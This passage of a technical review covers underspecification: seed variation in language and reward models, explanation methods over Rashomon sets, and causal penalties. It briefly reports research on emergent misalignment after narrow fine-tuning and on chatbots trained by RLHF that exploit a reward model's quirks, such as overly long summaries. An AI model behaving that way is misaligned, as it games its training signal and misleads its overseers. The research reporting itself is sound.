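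After the changes, accuracy fell and the networks' scores varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed each reversed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Time of day is related to kidney function, which varies over the day, as well as to routine. Still, in a preliminary test, a network trained without time stamps was just as accurate on held-out data. The original networks therefore did not need to rely on the time, as the theory predicts when the problem is underspecification rather than structural failure.

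### Language shortcuts

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already found an example in language. They fine-tuned the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting parameters of the final classifier and the order of the examples. In the training data, a sentence usually implies another that reuses its words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which has the same words as "the lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it.

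On ordinary held-out examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The runs differed mainly on tests of this shortcut and were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the test set. Even the best run was only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so no run had fully learned the grammar. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that there are many such regions and that training is equally likely to end in any of them.

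D'Amour and colleagues extended this work to pretraining. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for gender stereotypes, they measured how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They did the same for other jobs and correlated these differences with the share of women in each job in the United States. The models were all similarly accurate at rating similarity, but this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, particularly in the pronoun task. Accuracy did not depend much on the strength of the stereotype in either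 task, so a developer could have chosen a less stereotyped model with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Language models with different seeds

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to models that generate text. They retrained the Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so that each size had ten versions with different seeds. Versions of the same size had very similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs at the largest size whose training had been unstable. But versions of the same size often chose different answers to the same question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean the same answer about five times in eight.

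These small models also varied widely on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation to the tests, some of which are short or poorly made, rather than to real differences between the models. Any result that rests on a single bias score is open to the same doubt, though the correlations that D'Amour and colleagues measured differed systematically between pretraining runs.

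Disagreement between seeds can grow even as models improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five versions of each Pythia model gave to the next word. Early in training, the versions became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply when they began to use context, although each was still getting better at prediction. Versions of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but versions of the smallest never did. For rare words, the versions ended up less alike than they had been before training.

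Some abilities also appear in one training run but not in another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, successes and failures. Larger models succeeded more often, so an ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size may have been becoming more likely at smaller sizes too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness within the training of Pythia models, where an ability appears abruptly once a model has learned the attention patterns (ways of combining information from different words) that the task requires.

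### What fine-tuning inherits

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the clearest recent demonstration. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on text about the positions of 5,175 cities. The text contained statements such as the distance between two cities, but never the cities' coordinates. The models' final losses were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. Each training example used four cities in the Americas or four elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

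Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models scored above 30%. Many models that failed the mixed test matched the successful ones on new unmixed examples, where the median accuracy was 89%. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of success on the mixed test, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the best 15. The fine-tuning seed affected the results much less than the pretraining seed did, except for models near the middle of the range.

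To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activity of a good one, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Their accuracy on the mixed test rose from about 7% to 28% and 27%. When the poor models instead learned to copy the good model's outputs, they agreed with it more often but did no better on the test. Models can therefore agree on nearly all their outputs and still represent the cities differently enough to affect a later task. The main experiment is artificial, but copying internal activity also worked in real language models. In one 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it raised accuracy on a test of two-step reasoning from 26% to 40%.

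Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one such fine-tuning to look for a version that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. They could also predict the model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. Both findings fit Yang and Park's conclusion that the pretrained model largely determines the outcome, but a search over learning schedules cannot rule out better solutions that other methods might reach.

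### Reward models

Underspecification has practical consequences for reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model gives each answer a score, and it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$P(y_2\text{ preferred})=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\bigr)$$

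where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the data leave the overall level of the scores open. This ambiguity is harmless when a developer uses one reward model to compare answers. A more serious problem arises when reward models rank new answers differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a chatbot to produce answers with high scores, and these can be very unlike the answers that people originally compared.

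In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned every version five times, producing 25 reward models per size. The largest models' accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to select the best of 16 summaries, their selections differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increased the disagreement, because it trained the chatbot to produce outputs that scored highly on the particular reward model used in training.

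Averaging several reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it could not correct errors all the models shared. For example, chatbots trained on the combined scores still wrote summaries that were too long. Comparing runs with different seeds would not have revealed this fault either.

Later studies of reward models support the same conclusion. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on Gemma-2B and trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same answers. The scores differed by more than constant shifts, but their variance alone does not show how often the models would rank two answers differently. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that good accuracy on a general benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to work well in RLHF. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from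 Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma kept different value biases even when their fine-tuning data and training settings were identical. This is evidence that preference data do not fully determine a reward model's values, but it does not measure random variation, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than a seed.

### Have scale and broader data reduced the problem?

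Scale has reduced some of the variation, but not all. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and continued training on a mixture of news and 10% exam questions. Some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored close to zero. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. The larger Pythia models also agreed more on their predictions by the end of training.

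Other comparisons are less encouraging. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50, and its copies varied less on pixelated images but more than twice as much when the contrast changed. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, and the larger one varied about ten times as much, even without a distribution shift. The gap between pretraining runs in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did not disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

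Broader data help if they contain cases in which the competing features disagree. In the two-feature example, suppose the features are independent in a fraction $q$ of the training cases and equal in the rest. A model whose weights sum to 1 then has a training error of $2qw_2^2$. With a margin of 0.01 for the Rashomon set, $w_2$ can be as high as 0.71 if $q$ is 1%, but only 0.22 if $q$ is 10%. If the features then become independent in all cases, the error can reach 1 for the model trained with $q$ at 1% and 0.1 for the one trained with $q$ at 10%. Adding more training cases in which the two features are equal would not help.

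Some real results fit this picture. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of exam questions above 20%, all 80 runs of the smaller Qwen model learned the format. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, provides training data from several sources and a validation set from a different one. The average standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The *WILDS* team suggests that the gap may be so small because the data is varied. However, a small spread does not mean the models work well, because every run could fail in the same way.

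Teney and colleagues argue that larger datasets and networks alone cannot remove underspecification, because some tasks depend on knowledge that the data do not contain. Direct evidence about the largest language models is scarce because pretraining them repeatedly is expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked computing power. They mention another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but that team has not released the intermediate versions, and even that model is small by current standards.

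## What does an explanation show when many models fit the data equally well?

If a training procedure could have returned many equally accurate models, a faithful explanation of the one it did return may describe something that arose by chance in training. Some explanation methods show how such models differ, while others hide the differences. The Shapley value has two versions, one of each kind.

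### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

In the two-feature example, the features are equal in every training case, so any linear model whose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to 1 fits perfectly. Suppose both features have a mean of 0, and take the input (1, 1). Each of these models predicts 1 for this input and 0 on average, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1.

The calculation uses $v(S)$, the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The average is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when both are. The two versions differ when only one feature is known.

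Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing feature with values from the whole training set, whatever the known feature is. These values average 0, so $v(\{1\})=w_1$ and $v(\{2\})=w_2$. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1\})-0\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-v(\{2\})\bigr)=\tfrac12 w_1+\tfrac12(1-w_2)=w_1$$

and, in the same way, $\phi_2=w_2$.

Conditional Shapley values fill in only what the known feature allows. If one feature is 1, so is the other, which means that $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=w_1+w_2=1$. Then

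$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

and $\phi_2$ is also ½, whatever the weights are.

| Weights | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The marginal values show which models will fail if the features stop being equal. But calculating them requires running the model on inputs such as (1, −2), which never occur in training, and the training data do not constrain the predictions there. A model with weights of −99 and 100 also fits the training data perfectly, and its marginal values for a prediction of 1 would be −99 and 100.

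Conditional values depend only on predictions for inputs that can occur. All the models agree on those inputs, so conditional values cannot distinguish them. This also holds for non-linear models. To distinguish models that agree on every realistic input, a method must either test them on unrealistic inputs or examine their internals.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a similar example, in which two binary features are always equal and the model copies the first. For the input (1, 1), the conditional values are 0.25 each, although the model ignores the second feature. They argue that the numbers fed into a model cause its output, regardless of how the real quantities they represent are related. Setting one of these numbers by hand leaves the others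 unchanged, as the marginal calculation assumes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland instead favoured conditional values for risk management, because marginal values can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. But conditional values are harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distributions are usually unknown and have to be estimated.

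Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the question, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values than by conditional values. This is expected because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its mean. The second experiment used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values shared the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal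 values did.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on a hospital tag therefore needs something like the marginal version. A biologist choosing genes for further tests may prefer the conditional version, although it can also assign importance to genes that are only correlated with the real causes.

### Using disagreement as a test

Differences between the explanations of equally accurate models could reveal underspecification. Hinns, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution*. They illustrate it with eight strings of five bits. The four positive strings, such as 01101, all have a 1 in the second, third and fifth places, and the four negative strings, such as 10010, have a 0 in all three. A rule that uses any one of these three bits therefore fits the data. With four more strings, including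 the negative string 10111, only the rule that uses the second bit still fits.

For their experiments they used random forests, models that average many decision trees. They trained 100 forests at each of several sample sizes, keeping only those that were accurate enough. For each forest they added up the SHAP values over the dataset and ranked the features by the totals. They then averaged the Kendall correlation $\tau_{ij}$ between the rankings over all pairs of the $K$ forests:

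$$T=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tau_{ij}$$

Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two rankings of three features differ only in that the last two are swapped, the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

On four public datasets (strings, house prices, abalone and mushrooms), the average correlation rose with sample size and then levelled off. Another test used 3,937 daily COVID-19 records from 12 UK regions. The forests used control measures, such as school closures, to predict whether the epidemic was growing. As the sample grew from 100 to 3,500 records, the explanations again became more alike.

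The forests also became more accurate with more data, so some of the extra agreement may reflect less noisy models. Hinns and colleagues did not check whether forests with different explanations behaved differently under distribution shift. Their printed formula for the totals adds positive and negative SHAP values, which can largely cancel over a dataset, so summing absolute values would give a more meaningful ranking.

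Their central assumption is that two models with the same explanation should count as the same model. The conditional values above are a counterexample, since they are identical for models whose errors after a shift range from 0 to 8. Wide disagreement between training runs is a useful warning of underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out, since a training procedure may pick the same model every time.

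### Measuring importance over the whole Rashomon set

Instead of relying on the models that training happens to return, researchers can look for the extremes of the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from model reliance, the factor by which a model's loss grows when someone scrambles a feature:

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

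An $MR$ of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest $MR$ over the Rashomon set.

Suppose the target in the two-feature example also contains noise with a variance of 0.1, so the best models have a loss of 0.1 rather than 0. Scrambling the second feature raises the loss to $0.1+2w_2^2$, which gives a reliance of $1+20w_2^2$. If the weights must lie between 0 and 1, model class reliance runs from 1 to 21 for each feature. An accurate model can therefore ignore either feature. But scrambling both together gives a reliance of exactly 21 for every model, so none can ignore both. The method allows features to be scrambled in groups, which makes it more informative when features are correlated.

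Fisher and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS, the proprietary score for predicting rearrest. They fitted a flexible class of models to the published scores and calculated how much an accurate model could rely on race, sex and possible proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors. COMPAS itself need not belong to this class, but the conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS. Calculating the range of possible reliance for neural networks also remains an open problem.

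Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found that the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set, the models that fit the data about equally well, can change drastically with small changes in the data. They resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times with replacement, and the number of models in the set varied from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured importance as a difference in loss, so 0 means that a model does not rely on the feature. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a good model can ignore it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that no good model can.

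Their alternative combines the resamples. For each resample $b$ of $B$, it finds the Rashomon set $R_b$ and the share of its models in which the importance $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ is at most $k$. It then averages these shares:

$$RID_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|R_b|}$$

Each resample counts equally, however many good models it yields. If a feature matters in 8 of 10 good models in one resample and in 300 of 1,000 in another, its average share is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55.

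In four simulations, the method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. Four simpler methods did too, but only this one gave intervals that contained the true importance about 95% of the time. The team then used it on 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors to find genes that predict high levels of viral RNA. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of good models on average. No earlier work had connected it with HIV. Model class reliance would have missed this gene, because the range it gave included zero in 96.2% of resamples.

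The figure of 78.4% describes a set of small decision trees, so it is not the probability that the gene affects HIV. To connect the set with the true process, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models whose losses are close to those of that process also give features nearly the right importance. They show that this assumption is realistic for some families of models. The two-feature example violates it because every perfect model has zero loss, whether it relies on the right feature or the wrong one.

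### Keeping only what every good model supports

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) reports a statement about a prediction only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data well. Such a statement might be that a feature raised the prediction, or that it mattered more than another feature. If any two models disagree about which of two features matters more, the paper leaves those features unranked.

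In Laberge and colleagues' first example, five neural networks learned a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. Four of the networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ for one input, so averaging the attributions or the ranks also put $x_2$ first. The fifth network, which ranked $x_1$ higher, had the second-lowest test error. Their method correctly did not rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ against each other, but still ranked both above $x_3$.

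They also compared two people whose COMPAS scores ProPublica had published: a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a score of 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model of the scores, race accounted for part of the difference. Among models with up to 2% more loss, race had a negative attribution in some, but age was the most important factor in all of them. Laberge and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish how COMPAS works, because their models had only seven features.

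One argument for rejecting a statement that is false for even one model in a thousand is that every model in the set is accurate enough to take seriously. Another is that majority votes can produce contradictions. If three models rank features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then a majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The ranking of features depends heavily on how large a loss counts as acceptable, and they offer no firm rule for choosing it. It also depends on the data. In the earlier example, the two features were independent in a fraction $q$ of the training cases, and the training error $2qw_2^2$ could be at most 0.01. For the input (1, 1), all the models agree that the first feature matters at least as much as the second only if $w_2$ can't exceed 0.5, which requires $q$ to be at least 2%. With fewer of these informative cases, the method must leave the two features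 unranked.

This caution discards information. In a study of income predictions from census data, Laberge and colleagues chose a tolerance that kept 54% of the statements a single model would have provided. A larger problem is that the consensus describes the whole set of good models, while a bank or hospital uses only one. If that model has weights of 0 and 1, it depends entirely on the second feature. The consensus omits this because it isn't true of other good models, so an auditor looking for spurious features would miss it.

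Agreement between the models' explanations also applies only to the models in the set. For one woman in the census data, every random forest they considered gave gender almost no importance. They suggest that a company she sued could cite this in court as evidence that none of its models relied on gender. But the forests also used the features "marital status" and "relationship", which can carry information about gender, so the result would not rule out indirect discrimination.

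### When agreement is evidence of truth

Wang and colleagues used their simulated datasets to test whether agreement between good models is a sign that their explanations are right about the data. For each dataset they took ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of one another. In one case, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. The team measured agreement as the average rank correlation between the models' feature rankings, and compared it across datasets with how well the explanations matched the true process:

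| Explanations compared | Correlation with correct strength | Correlation with correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Agreement between the models' explanations is therefore a good guide to whether the ranking of features is right, but a poor guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Agreement between their predictions was almost useless for judging the ranking, with correlations below 0.1. As the two-feature example shows, models can make the same predictions from different features.

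Wang and colleagues state that agreement between models' explanations does not guarantee that the explanations are correct, and their simulations left out some of the main ways agreement can mislead. In real data the true cause may be missing, and every accurate model may then rely on a substitute. In a structural failure, as with the ink marks around skin lesions, the explanations of all the most accurate models will agree on a spurious feature. Suppressor variables, such as the heartbeat sensor, also produce agreement, because a model must use them to be accurate.

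Ten models are also a small sample of a Rashomon set. If they share a training method that favours easily learned features, they may all rely on those features even when other equally accurate models do not. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the researcher has other reasons to think that accurate models must use the right features.

### Several explanations of one network

Choosing a single model does not remove the ambiguity, because one network can have several internal explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed this with two units that both copied the input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

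They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85, and on average there were 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates such as AND and OR. Second, they took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for units that matched the steps of each. A match counted only if changing the units always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

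As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

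These totals probably exaggerate the number of meaningfully different explanations, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection. But the two algorithms in the XOR network are different accounts of the same calculation, and both passed a strict causal test. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the network. They also accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they want evidence for this.

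*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for two sources of ambiguity. Attributions and probes are ambiguous because many explanations fit the same observations, so researchers should restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. Circuits are ambiguous because a network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, so researchers need more targeted interventions, such as switching off two mechanisms at once.

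### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that causal inference determines which claims about a network a given experiment can support. They illustrate this with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** if a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activity, information about refusal is present in that layer. The model may not use it.
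- **Intervention:** if changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may do so too, and new prompts may give different results.
- **Counterfactual:** to claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted, researchers need still stronger evidence or assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe their evidence as if it were of a stronger kind. For instance, if removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour, some conclude that they have found the mechanism responsible. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits show why this conclusion does not follow. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they can make, and the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence.

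In the two-feature example, anyone who can query the finished model with unequal feature values can find its exact weights. But these queries cannot show which feature the target will follow when the two differ in the world. Finding that out requires new cases or a causal assumption.

The same difficulty can arise inside a language model. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers those concepts, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

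## Can a causal penalty settle what the training data leave open?

A developer can build a causal assumption into training as a penalty. Causal regularisation looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$L(f)+\lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary average loss, $\Omega$ is a penalty that grows as the model departs from the causal assumption, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write both causal and generic penalties in this form, so the form alone does not make a method causal. Ridge regression has it too.

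### The invariance principle

Many causal penalties rest on an idea that Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. When other parts of a system change, the target goes on depending on its causal parents in the same way. If $Y$ is the target and $X_{\mathrm{pa}(Y)}$ its causal parents, then

$$P^e(Y\mid X_{\mathrm{pa}(Y)})\ \text{ is the same in every environment } e$$

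In the X-ray example, the opacity is a causal parent of the radiologist's written diagnosis. If a hospital redesigns its tags or starts to admit sicker patients, its radiologists will still call a given opacity pneumonia as often as before, but the share of tagged films with a pneumonia diagnosis can change.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, discuss the main exceptions:

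- **The change acts on the target itself.** A hospital might tell its radiologists to use a stricter definition of pneumonia.
- **A direct cause is missing from the data.** If radiologists also read the patients' notes, and one hospital's notes mention fever more often, the same opacity will lead to a diagnosis more often there.
- **A hidden variable affects both the target and one of its parents.** Part of their association is then not causal, and it can change.
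- **The target affects its own causes.** Price and supply, for example, influence each other.

A relation can also be stable without being causal. If all the environments have the same distribution, every feature's relation to the target is stable. Peters and colleagues therefore test every set of features for stability and keep only the features that belong to all the sets that pass. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every feature they keep is a causal parent of the target, but if the environments differ too little, they may keep none.

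The training environments also do not always contain the changes that come later. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives an example in which only one variable shifts between the training environments, while three shift in the new one. In this example, Peters and colleagues' method finds only some of the target's parents, and the relation between those parents and the target changes in the new environment.

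### Models that no penalty on predictions can separate

If two models give the same prediction for every training case, they have the same training loss and the same value for any penalty calculated from those predictions. In the two-feature example, where $y=x_1=x_2$ throughout the training data, no such penalty can distinguish weights of 1 and 0 from weights of 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which requires a magnet because the two look and weigh the same.

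A penalty can still favour one of the models if it depends on something else, such as the weights. Ridge regression with a very small $\lambda$ gives weights of about 0.5 and 0.5 here. It would give the same weights if the target followed the second feature, so the choice has no causal basis. A developer could get weights of 1 and 0 by penalising only the second weight, but she would have to know already that the second feature was the spurious one. If she believed the opposite, she would penalise the first weight and get 0 and 1, with an equally perfect fit. The information needed to decide between the models has to come from another environment, an intervention, prior knowledge or an assumption about the causal structure.

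Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a related result for data that come from several environments but carry no record of which case came from where. In their example, the first of two binary features matches the label in 75% of cases and the second in 85%. Two different processes could have produced exactly these data:

| Process | Feature | Match in environment 1 | Match in environment 2 | Match overall |
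|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A | Second | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B | First | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B | Second | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The stable feature is the first one under process A and the second one under process B. The two processes produce identical pooled data, but anyone who knows which environment each case came from can tell them apart. Lin and colleagues prove that such a rival process exists whenever the spurious features are related to the label.

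They also tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label followed the digit's shape in one version of the data and its colour in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from pooled data, was 67.2% accurate when shape was the right feature and 17.8% accurate when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL's built-in bias happened to suit the first version.

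### When new data are enough

We can add a second environment to the two-feature example, with as many cases as the first, in which the features are independent and the target still equals $x_1$. As before, a model whose weights sum to 1 has an error of $2w_2^2$ when the features are independent and none when they are equal, so its average error is $w_2^2$. This is zero only when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data from both environments finds these weights, so a causal penalty adds nothing.

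Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that this holds more widely. If the distribution of the inputs changes but the target depends on the full set of inputs in the same way everywhere, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation reach the same solution given unlimited data, and they need similar amounts of data to get close to it.

New environments help only if they contain inputs on which the competing models disagree. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where the label always equals one binary feature, and a second binary feature matches the label with a probability that varies between environments. A linear classifier can give some weight to the second feature and still label every case correctly, as long as it gives the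 first feature more. Even infinitely many such environments would not rule these classifiers out. They would make errors only if the second feature later took a value far from 0 and 1, such as −5.

### When a penalty is needed

In a structural failure, where the most accurate model on the training distribution must use a spurious feature, pooling the data may not be enough. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, give an example in which $X_1$ is a cause of the target and $X_2$ an effect:

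$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=Y+c+\varepsilon_2$$

$X_1$ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and $c$ is a shift that differs between environments. Suppose five equally large environments have shifts of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Least squares on the pooled data gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean squared error of 0.90. The causal weights, 1 and 0, have an error of 1, so ordinary training would not select them even with unlimited data from these environments. In a new environment with a shift of 10, the pooled model's error rises to 1.82, while the causal model's stays at 1.

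A simple causal penalty can correct this. Let $\Omega$ be the square of the model's mean error in each environment, averaged over the five environments. A model with weights $1-b$ and $b$ has a mean error of $-bc$ in an environment with shift $c$, so $\Omega=8b^2$. Training then minimises

$$(1-b)^2+b^2+8b^2+\lambda\,8b^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{1}{10+8\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the pooled model, and as $\lambda$ grows the weights approach 1 and 0. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own penalty in a similar example.

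In the original two-feature example, by contrast, every model whose weights sum to 1 has zero error on all the training data, so this penalty is zero for all of them and increasing $\lambda$ has no effect. Resolving underspecification requires cases in which the features disagree, or knowledge of which feature is right. To correct a structural failure, there must be a reason to accept a worse fit to the training data, and a penalty on differences between environments can provide one. D'Amour and colleagues likewise describe multi-environment causal methods as remedies for structural failure.

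The value of $\lambda$ also determines how large a shift the model is suited to. If future shifts can be anything up to $C$ in either direction, the worst-case error is smallest when $b=1/(2+C^2)$. For $C=10$, this gives $b=1/102$, which training reaches with $\lambda=11.5$. The worst-case error is then 0.990, slightly lower than the causal model's. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) proposes a penalty explicitly meant to protect against interventions up to a given strength rather than arbitrary ones.

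### Where the extra information comes from

Causal penalties differ most in the information they add to the training data, and each kind relies on its own condition:

| Source of information | What the penalty discourages | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Several environments | Errors or best-fitting weights that differ between environments | The spurious features' relation to the target changes between environments, but the way the target depends on its causes does not |
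| Interventions or edited cases, such as films with swapped tags | Predictions that change with the edit | The edit does not change the right answer |
| Prior knowledge, such as a causal diagram or features that people have marked as irrelevant | Reliance on the features judged irrelevant | The people are right |
| An assumption about how causes are arranged | Models that the assumption makes unlikely | The assumption holds, which the training data may be unable to show |

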